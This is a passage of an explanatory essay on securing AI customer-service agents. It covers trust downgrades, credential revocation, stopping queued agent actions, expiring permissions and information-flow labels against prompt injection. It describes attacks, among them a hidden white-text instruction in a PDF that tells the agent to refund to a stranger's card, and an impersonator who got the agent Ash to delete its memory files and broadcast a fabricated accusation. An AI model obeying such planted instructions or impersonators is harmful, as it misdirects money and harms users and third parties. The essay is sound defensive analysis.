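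The 100-operation window also has a drawback. A violation drops out of the record after 100 further operations, so a patient attacker could wait for that to happen.

SAFEFLOW's published results are very good, but they don't test these rules. The main benchmark has 332 scenarios built around deceptive screens, such as a pop-up that offers a discount in return for a social security number. Ten models took unsafe actions in 56% to 79% of the scenarios without SAFEFLOW and in none with it. Each scenario consists of one screen and one instruction, so there is hardly any history on which to base lowering or raising trust. SAFEFLOW also refused all 440 variants of the harmful tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark, which is closer to dealing with a hostile customer. But refusing harmful requests one at a time doesn't show whether a party that has lost trust should regain it.

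### Matching the response to the evidence

The shop can respond to suspicion in several ways, from mild to severe:

| Response | What happens in Dana's chat | When it is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the one request | The agent won't read out the card number, and carries on | The request breaks a rule, whatever Dana's motives |
| Narrow the permitted actions | She can track the coat and get a refund to the original card, but not to a new one | One flag |
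| Demand proof | She has to log in again before the agent changes anything | One or more flags that suggest an impostor |
| Pass to a human | A member of staff decides on the refund | One flag before a costly action, or flags from different detectors |
| End the session | The shop's software closes the chat | Several independent signs, or an open statement of harmful intent |

The cost of a mistake matters as much as its probability. Suppose a fraudulent refund costs the shop $240, driving away an honest customer costs $100, and a member of staff can review a case correctly for $6. After one flag, with a 15% chance of hostility, paying the refund automatically has an expected cost of $37 and ending the chat $85, so the $6 review is clearly the best choice. After two independent flags, the expected cost of ending the chat falls to $23, so the review is still better. Ending the chat becomes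 cheaper only when the chance of hostility exceeds 94%, which takes three independent flags. Real reviewers make mistakes and customers don't like waiting, so the exact figures will differ, but the example shows why a shop with staff available should seldom let a classifier end a conversation.

The decision also depends on the action requested. Telling a probable fraudster when the shop opens does no harm, so even a 77% chance of hostility is no reason to refuse. The mildest response should therefore apply only to the request that raised suspicion. Models can find this difficult. Tests with TACT-Bench, a benchmark of gradual manipulation, found that agents under attack may also fail the legitimate request.

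Narrowing works best when the shop's software does it, by removing the new-card refund from the agent's tools for the rest of the chat.

Ending a session also needs software support. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had their own email accounts, chat channels and computers. Under pressure from one researcher, an agent named Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered each time someone new addressed it because it had no way to mute anyone or stop itself.

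Passing a case to a person works only if someone is available to review it. OpenAI advises developers to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval and to "fail closed" when review is unavailable, which means blocking the action. For the shop, a doubtful refund request at three in the morning should wait until staff arrive, and the agent should tell Dana that it has to wait.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI do

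*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's published description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks how to whittle a knife so that they can kill their sister. Claude should refuse, and it may then stay "more wary for the remainder of the interaction", even if the user says they were joking or changes the subject. This makes sense because a user who meant it would also claim to be joking, so the claim is weak evidence.

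The passage allows wariness but doesn't require it, and it leaves open which later requests Claude should treat differently. Its example is an open statement of intent, which is far stronger evidence than a classifier's flag. For less obvious cases, Askell and Carlsmith recommend imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million would use them to harm others. It can help with other tasks even if most senders mean badly, because the possible harm is small. The shop needs to weigh the likelihood and size of a loss in the same way when it handles refunds.

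Under Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, unfounded suspicion is also a failure. Claude should avoid refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, or assuming bad intent unnecessarily. It doesn't have to be the last line of defence, because Anthropic and the businesses that use Claude can have their own safeguards. Claude can treat another party's AI agent with suspicion once that agent is clearly adversarial. These are Anthropic's aims, and the company acknowledges that its models may behave differently in practice.

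According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the service around its models may send a request to GPT-5.2, an older model, if automated systems classify it as risky cybersecurity work. In July, Vaughan (2026) described the classifier moving high-risk traffic from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.2 and, in other cases, suppressing the response. OpenAI can also temporarily revoke access to some models available through its API when suspicious activity exceeds set thresholds.

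OpenAI expects the measures to affect a very small portion of traffic, but most of the flagged requests could still be honest. In the shop's example, the detector flags fewer than 6% of chats, and 85% of those are innocent. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the measures may affect legitimate developers and security professionals while the company calibrates its classifiers.

Rerouting to a less capable model makes sense when the danger comes from what the model itself can do, because a weaker model gives an attacker less help. It would be a poor choice for the shop, where the danger comes from the refund tool. A weaker model with the same tool could be easier to fool, since models differed widely on KC-Bench's identity checks. The shop should keep the better model and remove its access to the refund tool.

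Users also need to know that a downgrade has happened. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) reports that Codex shows a notice when it reroutes a request, and that the logs record which model answered. Askell and Carlsmith set a similar standard for Claude, which may decline without giving its reasons but shouldn't deliberately give a worse answer while implying it's the best it can do. The shop can follow the same rule by telling Dana that it can't send a refund to a new card in this chat and how to reach someone who can. It doesn't have to reveal what triggered the flag, since that would help a thief avoid it next time.

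### Whether lost trust should come back

Trust should be able to recover after a flag because most people with one flag are honest, and a permanent downgrade would keep punishing them for the detector's mistake. It would also affect more people over time. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of honest chats at random, 64% of honest customers will have at least one flag after 20 chats. In practice, false flags will cluster on people whose lives or work look odd to the detector, so fewer people will be flagged, but those people will be flagged repeatedly.

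However, an attacker can easily behave well. Someone who wants a fraudulent refund can ask five polite questions about delivery times first, and if each exchange restores some trust, the attacker only has to be patient. The shop has reason to restore trust more slowly than it removes it, because a wrongly flagged customer usually loses some time, while a customer whose trust is wrongly restored may leave with $240.

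Proof of identity doesn't always justify restoring trust either. If Dana was flagged for giving the wrong ZIP code, a fresh login with a passkey resolves most of the doubt. But if she was flagged for reporting three missing parcels this year, the login only confirms that she is the customer who made those reports. Courier records or a photograph of the delivery would be more useful to the shop.

Identity still has some bearing on intent. People who have verified their identity have more to lose by cheating, so the share of hostile sessions among them is probably lower. If it is one in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the chance that a session with the same flag is hostile is less than 2% instead of 15%. OpenAI's Trusted Access programme for security professionals is consistent with this reasoning. Vetted users get fewer classifier refusals for work such as malware analysis, but OpenAI still blocks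 malicious activity such as credential theft.

The same programme offers a way out of a lasting downgrade. According to Vaughan, repeated flags can lead OpenAI to reroute every request from an account until the user resolves the flags through Trusted Access or the restriction lifts. Having both routes is sensible because an honest engineer can end the restriction early by being vetted, and someone who doesn't want to hand over identity documents isn't restricted permanently.

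The shop could set separate rules for each action. Dana should still be able to track her coat after the flag. Refunds to a new card should stay blocked for the rest of the chat, whatever she types, unless a member of staff clears them. If she asked for the card number only to find out which card she used, the agent can read out the last four digits, which would be of little use to a thief. Insisting on the full number after that would be further evidence against her, but accepting the four digits would be only weak evidence that she is honest, since a clever thief would accept them too.

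A flag that nobody confirms should expire, perhaps after a few months. A restriction that ends with the chat, however, is easy to escape.

### When the other party opens a new chat

After DynaTrust isolates an agent, the system starts a clean replacement. In the 100-turn run, the replacement's score reached about 0.95 within three turns. This is safe because the system's operator supplies the replacement. In a shop, however, customers can give themselves a clean start by closing the chat and opening another.

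In a study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher who wasn't the owner of the agent Ash kept asking it for sensitive information about other users. Ash identified the requests as suspicious, refused to cooperate further with that person, and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" on Discord, the chat service the agents used. Ash noticed because every Discord account has an ID that stays the same when the display name changes.

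Next, the researcher opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name. The new channel contained none of the earlier messages or warnings, and Ash accepted the name without checking the ID. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. The researcher was also able to change the agent's name and reassign administrative access. This was one successful attack on one agent, so it doesn't show how often such attacks work, but the attacker needed no technical skill beyond opening a new conversation.

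Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, so that the agent can check it in every channel. That would fix the identity check, but in a new conversation the agent still wouldn't know about suspicions raised in an old one. For that, the shop needs a record of flags outside the chat that its software checks whenever a session starts or someone requests a sensitive action.

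The shop also has to decide what to attach each flag to. An attacker can escape a flag on a chat by starting a new chat, or a flag on a user account by registering another account. It's harder to get Dana's refund without using Dana's order. If the shop also flags the order and the new card number, the next person who tries to send that refund to a new card will trigger the flag, whatever name they use.

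This could let someone with a grudge open chats in Dana's name and make suspicious requests until the shop treats her account as dangerous. A flag on an order should therefore make the shop ask for stronger proof of identity, not lock the account. Dana can log in with her passkey, which an impostor can't do. That is enough here because the doubt is whether someone else is using her name.

Sharing suspicions between agents is even riskier. A researcher using the same false identity made up an accusation, telling Ash that a person called "Haman Harasha" was planning to harm Chris and all Jews, and asked it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its whole contact list and tried to publish a post on a social network for AI agents. A shared record is safer if only the shop's software can write to it, and if each entry includes only what someone asked for and when, with no judgment of the person.

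If staff investigate a flag and find that a thief has been using Dana's login, lowering the trust level in one chat won't be enough, because the thief's access token will still work everywhere else until the shop cancels it.

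## Withdrawing trust when a credential or permission is revoked

A thief in a café watches Dana type her phone's PIN and takes the phone at 13:30. Her passkey is on the phone and the PIN unlocks it, so the thief passes every check in the shop's chat. By 13:47 the agent has changed the delivery address and approved a $240 refund to a card ending in 4417. The shop sends refunds to its payment processor in batches, and this one is queued for 14:30. At 14:05 Dana borrows a phone and tells the shop that her account has been stolen.

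The shop's obvious response is to revoke the credential or permission, which means cancelling it before it expires. Whether that stops the refund depends on which systems receive notice of the revocation, how soon, and whether the refund still needs the credential.

### How soon each service finds out

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard way to cancel an OAuth token. The client sends the token to a special address at the authorization server, which marks it as invalid. Most clients also hold a longer-lived refresh token, which they can use to get a new access token if only the access token is cancelled. The last draft before publication recommends that a server cancelling a refresh token also cancel the access tokens that came from the same permission, if it can.

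The authorization server knows about the cancellation immediately. Other services may not, because there are two common ways to check a token.

An opaque token is a random string, so the order system has to query the authorization server for the token's owner and permissions, a step called introspection. If the order system does this at every call, the first call after the cancellation fails.

A self-contained token carries the account, the scope and the expiry time, along with the authorization server's digital signature. The order system can verify the signature by itself, which is fast and works even when the login service is down. But cancelling the token doesn't alter the signature, so the order system goes on accepting it until it expires. The final draft recommends that servers keep any such delay short and forbids clients to use a token once the server has confirmed the cancellation,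 but a thief who has copied the token has no reason to obey.

Suppose the shop's tokens last 60 minutes and the thief's was issued at 13:47. A service that checks only the signature and the expiry time will accept it until 14:47, which is 42 minutes after Dana's call and 17 minutes after the refund goes out. If reports of theft arrive at random moments, a stolen token will keep working for an average of half its lifetime, or 30 minutes, after the report. Five-minute tokens would reduce the average to two and a half minutes, but an hour-long chat would then need twelve tokens instead of one.

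Asking the login service at every call adds a round trip to each use of a tool, and when the service fails, the order system must either refuse everyone or stop checking. Saving each answer for 30 seconds reduces the traffic, but a revoked token may then keep working for up to 30 seconds. The shop can use different rules for different requests, accepting a self-contained token when someone wants to track a parcel and asking the login service before it moves money.

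### Broadcasting a revocation

The authorization server can also send out revocation notices itself. The OpenID Foundation, an industry body that publishes login standards, has specifications for this. Its Shared Signals Framework defines how one system, the transmitter, sends security events to another, the receiver. Two companion documents define the events.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight kinds of event, including a revoked session, a changed credential, and a change in someone's assessed risk to low, medium or high. A revocation event can name both a user and a device, and it then applies to every session that matches both. The shop could use this to end Dana's sessions on her stolen phone without ending the one on her laptop.

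The other document is RISC (Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination), from the OpenID Foundation (2025). It covers problems with whole accounts, and its "account disabled" event can include "hijacking" as the reason. Slides from FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, also list an event for a compromised credential. If Dana logs in to the shop through an outside provider, the shop would want these messages from that provider.

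A revocation message still takes time. In CAEP's sample event for a revoked session, the transmitter issued the message 168 seconds after the revocation. Those figures only illustrate the format, but a refund can go out in less time. The specifications also let the receiver decide how to respond. If the shop's software records the event but nobody has connected it to the refund queue, the refund still goes out.

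All three specifications are final. The OpenID Foundation reports that 111 of its 433 members voted, enough for the 20% quorum, and its *Shared Signals Working Group* page dates the approval to September 2, 2025. The CAEP Interoperability Profile, which is meant to make different companies' CAEP products work together, is not final. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), comments during the review showed that the draft needed changes. On September 15, 2026, the working group agreed to revise it and start again, with 15 days of internal review, 60 days of public review and a two-week vote, so the vote could not end before mid-December.

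### Whether earlier requests still count

Some revocations affect only later actions. If an employee at one of the shop's suppliers leaves her job at 17:00 and the supplier cancels her access, the order she placed at 15:00 is still valid because she was authorized to place it at the time.

When a credential turns out to have been stolen, every request made with it since the theft becomes suspect, including those the shop has already carried out. The thief's login at 13:40 passed the cryptographic checks, but it didn't show that the credential's owner was the one logging in.

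| | The job ended | The credential was stolen |
|---|---|---|
| New requests | Refuse | Refuse |
| Completed requests | Leave them | Review each one since the earliest likely time of the theft |
| Queued requests | Run them if someone still responsible wants them | Hold them until the real account holder confirms |
| Information already disclosed | No action | Tell the account holder what the thief may have seen |
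| Logins and contact details added in the meantime | Remove any that belonged to the job | Remove them all until the account holder confirms |

The last row is easy to forget. If the thief added a passkey from another phone at 13:41, they could use it to log back in even after the shop cancelled every token and demanded a fresh login.

OAuth's revocation standard, *RFC 7009 on OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (IETF, 2013), suits cases where trust ends only from the moment of revocation. It describes revocation as a way for a client to report that a token is "no longer needed". *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes something closer to what the shop needs after a theft. A security tool or an outside login provider could send one request to have an authorization server cancel all of a user's tokens and require a new login. The proposal is an individual's draft that expires on August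 29, 2026, not a standard. It would also only prevent later use of the tokens, so the shop would still have to deal with everything since 13:30.

To review requests made since the theft, the shop needs to know when the theft happened. CAEP's timestamps give the time of the revocation or credential change, so a message about Dana might give only 14:06, when the shop acted, and not 13:30, when the trouble started. Digital certificates, which websites use to prove their identity, handle this better because whoever revokes one can add an "invalidity date" for when the key was probably compromised. The shop can estimate such a date from Dana's own account, logins on unfamiliar devices, and the last action that only she could have taken. When these disagree, it should start from the earliest plausible time. Reviewing a few genuine requests takes some staff time, but starting too late could leave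 the thief's address on the order.

The thief's behaviour shouldn't count against Dana either. If the chat raised a flag at 13:45, the shop should move it from her record to the card ending in 4417.

### Why a stopped task can still act

At 14:06 a member of staff cancels the agent's task, ends the process that was running the chat, and revokes the thief's token. All three steps succeed. At 14:30 a separate program, the queue worker, picks up the refund and sends it to the payment processor using the shop's own payment key, without checking the thief's token.

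Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, take this problem apart. Each step proves something narrower than the staff member wants to know:

| Step | What success proves | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | A service accepted the request to stop | Work that the task has already handed on continues |
| End the process | One program has stopped | Queued jobs, scheduled jobs and other agents continue |
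| Revoke the token | The issuer no longer honours that token | Jobs that no longer need the token continue |

Cancellation is cooperative in both MCP and A2A, so a request to stop work doesn't prove that the work has stopped. Zhu and Wang also cite an earlier study, *Stop Means Stop*, which found that tasks in agent software kept running after cancellations and timeouts, and that some work ran twice.

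Stopping everything the chat touched would be a mistake too, because the queue worker also pays refunds to other customers. The shop has to shut off one source of authority, Dana's compromised login, and leave the rest running. Zhu and Wang call such a source a root, and the state the shop wants *root-scoped quiescence*, in which no protected action can still take effect using that root's authority.

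### The cut, the fences and the verdict

Each root has a version number, which Zhu and Wang call its epoch. For example, if Dana's login is at epoch 7, every job the thief started carries that number.

The shop first makes the *cut*, a single transaction in which its software retires epoch 7, moves the account to epoch 8, and freezes a list of the services involved and the messages in transit between them. After that, nothing can create or widen a permission under epoch 7. The cut alone doesn't stop the refund, because the refund already exists.

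Each service then records a *fence* in its own log, and after that entry it refuses any action that relies on epoch 7. If the payment gateway records its fence nine seconds after the cut, a refund it accepted five seconds after the cut still counts as accepted, but the gateway has to write a receipt for it so that somebody can deal with it. Each service compares the action only with its own fence, so nobody has to reconcile clocks across companies.

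Next, the software accounts for messages in transit. An order system could report that it has nothing left to send, then send a refund message. If the queue reported that it was empty just before that message arrived, both reports would be accurate, but together they would miss the refund. Every message therefore has its own identifier, and each one sent must match one that a service accepted, refused or let expire.

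Some work may have another justification. Suppose the thief also asked the warehouse to hold the parcel, which the warehouse may do on its own authority. The hold can continue if the software reruns the permission check, records the warehouse as the new basis, and leaves the operation unchanged. Recording a new basis without rerunning the check isn't enough. The refund to a new card can't continue this way because it needs both the shop's permission and Dana's approval, and one of them is gone.

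A verifier then gives one of three verdicts:

- *Quiescent*: every fence is up, and the records account for every job and message that relied on the old epoch.
- *Not quiescent*: there is evidence of something still live, such as a refund that no fence has stopped.
- *Indeterminate*: evidence is missing or contradictory, so nobody can tell.

A timeout never turns the last two into the first. Zhu and Wang prove that, under the assumptions they list, their protocol never declares quiescence falsely. They also show why it sometimes cannot reach a definite answer. If a payment processor offers no way to look up a refund, block it or set an expiry time, the shop sees the same thing whether or not a refund is pending there. No software on the shop's side can tell the two cases apart, so "indeterminate" is the only honest answer.

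Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 17 cases. All came out as expected, and a separate checking program produced the same results. In the most useful cases, a worker process scheduled an action, acknowledged an order to cancel it, and then attempted it anyway. The action went through in both cases that relied on cancellation alone and in the one that had a cut without a fence. The service refused the action in both cases that had a cut and a fence. It also refused after a restart, and when a second process had loaded its data before the cut.

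They then made 44 faulty versions of the recorded traces, for instance by moving a message to after the cut. They recalculated the checksums each time so that a simple mismatch would not reveal the tampering. The checker rejected all 44 versions.

These tests show that the program does what its designers intended, and that the fence is what stops the late action. They don't show how often late actions occur in practice, or whether real services would cooperate. The tests ran locally, with harmless records in place of payments and no real provider. Zhu and Wang argued from definitions that ending a process or revoking a token is not enough, without measuring either one. Their proof also depends on a complete list of the services an agent can reach, which a shop may struggle to keep if its agent uses outside tools. A verdict of "quiescent" concerns only future actions and doesn't mean that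 anyone has reversed the refund.

### Permissions that close with the subtask

The shop would have less to clean up if fewer unneeded permissions were still active when the theft was discovered. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents, which often keep access to a file or a command long after the step that needed it.

His system, PORTICO, sits between the model and its tools. In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its test, then asks for a second file. A contract written before the task allows this, so PORTICO issues a handle, which is a reference tied to that file, the permitted operation and the current epoch. When the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the tools the model can see and blocks any attempt to reuse it, so the model can no longer access the file even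 if it remembers the name.

The signal that closes a permission must come from a source the model doesn't control, such as a test that PORTICO itself launched, so the model can't close a permission by writing that the subtask is complete. Reopening a closed permission takes a new event such as human approval, and a request from the model isn't enough.

Santos-Grueiro tested the effect of withdrawing permissions by comparing PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs of one test. When the agent then tried to reread a file after its permission should have ended, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. In a scripted test of six late writes, PORTICO allowed none and the other version allowed all six. The counts were the same in a test with a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, that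 covered file changes, version control changes, and network traffic.

Those results follow almost directly from the design. The effect on task completion is more informative. On 37 coding tasks, many of which needed extra access partway through, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of allowed tools. It stayed within the contract in every run with PORTICO and in about 92% of runs with the fixed list. When Santos-Grueiro removed temporary permissions, so that the agent had only its starting access, the success rate fell to 21%. In a supplementary test on real software projects, the agent completed 31 of 42 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 with the version that never closed a permission. Some contracts closed access too early or gave no trusted way to get it back, and sometimes the model didn't request it again.

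The contract is also a weak point. For the main results, the same contract was used to set the rules and to judge the outcome, so one that allowed too much would have scored just as well. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write, or whether two people would write the same one.

Leaving permissions open is also risky. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that keeping approvals beyond their original context made attacks on coding agents more successful.

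In the shop, the tool for refunds to a new card would appear when Dana approves a particular refund and disappear when the order system records that refund. Like a single-use approval, this would have limited the thief to the refunds they had approved, but it would not have stopped the refund in the queue, because its permission was open when the agent used it. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges this gap. His tests handled one request at a time, and he warns that when calls overlap, the software must check the handle again immediately before the action takes effect.

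### Checking again at the moment of effect

Programmers call this gap a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks that something is allowed, then acts on the old answer after the situation has changed. Zhou and Zhang point out that agents widen the gap because one agent can pass work to another, which may continue after the plan has changed, and a saved copy of a document can outlast the right to read it. Checking only the call that started the work misses both problems.

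Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives an example from trading. An agent has permission to place an order while its authority is at epoch 41, and the order joins a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. A worker that treats queued orders as approved would still send the order, but one that compares epochs refuses it, and the order then needs full authorization under the new limit.

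In that example, the conditions that justified the limit had changed, perhaps because the market had, but nobody had revoked a token or edited a policy. A system waiting for a revocation message would therefore have sent the order. Checking just before an action takes effect catches credentials that are no longer valid and also permissions whose justification no longer holds.

Changing the epoch stops everything that relied on the old authority, which is the right response to a stolen phone. Shajari also keeps a second version number for the conditions on a single action. If Dana had only changed her mind about one refund, the shop could change that number to stop just that refund.

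He tested the design only in trading, with a simulated broker, and says the results don't show that it would prevent harm in other fields. The case for a late check depends little on those tests, because the check takes one comparison and uses information that didn't exist when the job joined the queue.

The worker should compare the epoch and mark the refund as "sending" in a single database transaction, so that the revocation comes either before both steps or after both. If the worker instead reads the epoch, pauses, and then sends the refund, the revocation can happen during the pause. A small gap remains even with the transaction, because the payment processor belongs to another company and can't join it. Once the refund is on its way to the processor, the shop can only find out what happened to it.

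### What happens to Dana's refund

When Dana calls at 14:05, she can't prove much, because her passkey is on the stolen phone and anyone might know her date of birth. The shop should act anyway, because at this stage it only has to put things on hold. If the caller is a prankster, Dana gets her refund a day late, whereas if the caller is Dana and the shop insists on full proof, the money leaves in 25 minutes. But releasing the refund needs strong proof from a source other than the phone.

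The most urgent step is at the queue, where the shop raises the account from epoch 7 to epoch 8 and makes sure the worker checks the number. Then it revokes the tokens and the passkey on the phone, and removes any login added since 13:30. If it revoked the credentials first and somebody got stuck on the passkey, the batch could leave in the meantime.

What the shop can do about the refund depends on how far it has got:

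| Status of the refund | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | Cancels the approval request; nothing has left |
| In the shop's queue | Lets the fence do its work: the worker finds epoch 7 and refuses the refund |
| Sent to the processor, no reply yet | Looks it up by its reference number, without sending it again or assuming that it failed |
| Accepted by the processor | Asks the processor to cancel it, if that is possible |
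| Paid | Reports the fraud to the processor and the card's issuer, and tries to recover the money |

Here the refund is still in the queue, so at 14:30 the worker refuses it and pays everyone else in the batch.

If the batch had left at 14:04, the refund might have been in the middle row, where mistakes are easiest to make. Zhu and Wang discuss AID-Guard, a system that treats a revocation as having no effect on a request already submitted. Because the request may have succeeded, the software has to keep it marked as unresolved until the provider gives a final answer. If a shop assumed the refund was cancelled and later issued Dana a proper one, it could pay the $240 twice.

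The address change went through at 13:43, before any fence was in place, so a check at the moment of effect can't help. The change falls in the period the theft has put in doubt. If the coat is still in the warehouse, staff can restore the old address. If the shop has already booked a courier whose system can't look up or change a delivery, the verdict on the session stays indeterminate, and someone has to phone the depot.

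## Lowering trust after the agent reads untrusted material

A week after the theft, Dana has her account back and the coat has arrived with a torn lining. She logs in, asks for a refund to the original card, and uploads a PDF that the courier sent her about the damaged parcel. The agent opens it. Someone has added instructions under the photographs, in white text on a white page, for the agent to refund the order to a card ending in 9921 and tell the customer that her money is on its way.

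Dana has done nothing to lower the shop's confidence in her identity or intentions, but the agent's context now includes the PDF. The model receives the shop's instructions, Dana's messages and the PDF as one run of text, and it can't reliably tell instructions it should follow from material it should only read. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) traces prompt injection, the attack that exploits this confusion, to that shared channel. If the model now proposes a refund, the shop can't tell from the proposal whether Dana or the stranger wanted it.

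Newer models are harder to fool. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tested models against 105 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data of simulated workplaces. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5 resisted all of them, even with the safety policies under test switched off. But AgentDojo dates from 2024, and real attackers adapt. Zhou and colleagues note that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. The shop therefore needs a limit on refunds that holds even when the model has been fooled.

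### How a label follows the text

Information-flow control, an old computer security technique, tracks where data came from and restricts what it may influence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that applies the technique to agents. The software around the model does the tracking, so a fooled model can't alter it.

In its simplest form, the method uses two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted:

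1. Every message brings a label into the context. The operator's instructions and the user's messages count as trusted, and a tool's result takes its label from the data that the tool read.
2. The context takes the most restrictive label it has met. One untrusted message makes the whole context untrusted.
3. Everything the model then writes inherits the context's label, because nobody can say for certain which part of the context shaped it.
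4. Before a tool runs, the software checks the labels on the call and its arguments against a policy. An action with real consequences, such as a payment, needs trusted labels throughout.
5. The result takes the combined label of the arguments and the data, and returns to the context.

Another set of labels protects secrets. Each text has a list of people who may read it, and a text derived from two others may go only to people on both lists. If only staff may see the notes on Dana's account, the agent can't send the courier a message that draws on them. Costa and colleagues note that this rule doesn't prevent injections, but it limits what a stranger can gain by steering the agent.

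### Dana's PDF in five steps

The shop's policy allows a refund only from a trusted context:

| Step | What happens | Label of the new text | Label of the context | Refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana logs in and asks for her money back | Trusted | Trusted | Available |
| 2 | The agent looks up the order: $240, delivered on Monday | Trusted | Trusted | Available |
| 3 | Dana uploads the PDF and the agent reads it | Untrusted | Untrusted | Unavailable |
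| 4 | The agent looks up the returns policy | Untrusted | Untrusted | Unavailable |
| 5 | The model proposes a $240 refund to the original card | Untrusted | Untrusted | The software refuses the call |

The returns policy in step 4 comes from the shop's own database, but the model chose the search terms after reading the PDF, so the result is also labelled untrusted. The lookup is still allowed because it doesn't modify anything.

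The software refuses the proposal in step 5 even though it is exactly what Dana wants. It would refuse even if the PDF contained only photographs, because the label records who could have influenced the agent, not whether anyone did. The software would have allowed the refund if the agent had issued it after step 2, before opening the PDF.

Two labels fit a personal assistant, whose user is also its principal. Dana is the shop's counterparty, so "trusted" can't mean that the shop believes her. Costa and colleagues also describe a finer label that suits the shop better, the set of people who could have written a text. Combining two texts gives the union of their sets. The context is {shop, Dana} after step 2 and {shop, Dana, anyone} after step 3. The refund rule can require that only the shop and Dana have contributed to the context, while a change to the shop's prices could require {shop}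 alone. If the courier sent its reports straight to the shop over an authenticated connection, the set would be {shop, Dana, courier}, and the shop could decide to accept the courier's word on damage.

### Why long sessions run out of permissions

These rules never raise a label once it has been lowered. If each step has a 10% chance of bringing in outside text, the chance that the context is still trusted after 20 steps is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. An agent that works all afternoon will almost certainly be unable to take any important action by the end.

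Costa and colleagues found that an ordinary GPT-4o agent completed 99% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 93% of its Slack tasks without protection, but only 38% and 20% with label checks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as paying a bill, which is what the checks are meant to prevent. Other failures were avoidable. In one Slack task, the agent fetched a list of channels although the user had already named the one it needed, and the list made the context untrusted.

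The shop could avoid that kind of waste by having the agent read less, or read later. It can't avoid the PDF if Dana's claim depends on it, so it needs some way to use the file without losing the refund tool:

| Way out | What happens to Dana's refund | What a hostile PDF can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the PDF out of the main model's sight | The context stays trusted and the tool stays available | Cause a false answer to a question about the PDF |
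| Give the PDF to a sub-agent | The sub-agent loses the refund tool and the main agent keeps it | Misuse any tool that the rules leave open to the sub-agent |
| Admit only the parts that the task needs | The main model reads the description of the damage | Get a false detail through because it looks relevant |
| Ask the principal to confirm | A member of staff approves the refund | Mislead a hurried reviewer |
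| Start a fresh context | The agent works from Dana's request and the order record | Very little, if nothing written after step 3 carries over |

### Keeping the raw text in a variable

FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable, a named container in the software's memory, and shows the main model only the name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text. If Dana wants the shop to forward her PDF to its returns department, the agent can call the messaging tool with the department's address and the variable that holds the PDF. The policy requires a trusted address but allows an untrusted attachment. FIDES hides a text only if reading it would lower the context's label, so the main model still sees the order record.

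When a task needs an answer from the hidden text, FIDES sends the task to a quarantined model, a separate language model with no tools, and puts the answer in another variable. A free-form answer could contain the stranger's instructions, so opening it would lower the label just as opening the PDF would. FIDES therefore lets the main model ask for an answer in a fixed form, which the software enforces. For example, the agent asks whether the report describes damage in transit, and the quarantined model can return only true or false. A policy may accept that answer in a trusted action because it carries at most one bit of the stranger's influence. The agent takes the amount and the card from the order record.

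The harm one bit can do depends on the question it answers. A false "true" might get Dana an undeserved $240 refund, but she could also have tried to get one by lying in the chat. If the agent asked which of five cards should receive the money, the answer would carry only a little more than two bits, yet whoever wrote a hostile file could choose the card.

Costa and colleagues tested these ideas on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, using the benchmark's strongest standard attack. The completion rates here are plain averages of its four environments:

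| Set-up, with GPT-4o | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with its checks switched off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |

The paper's introduction reports that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent, 50% against 42%, when both run under the same checks. FIDES scores 34 points lower than an agent with no protection. A better model recovers some of that loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the basic agent under the same checks grew to 16 points because o1 handled the variables more competently.

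The zeros show that the checks hold if the labels and the policy are right, but a shop has to get those right itself. AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A shop has no such list of attacks and has to guess which fields an attacker can write to. The researchers also excluded a few cases that the benchmark had scored as attacks, such as a Slack message that their policy permitted.

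### Giving the file to a sub-agent

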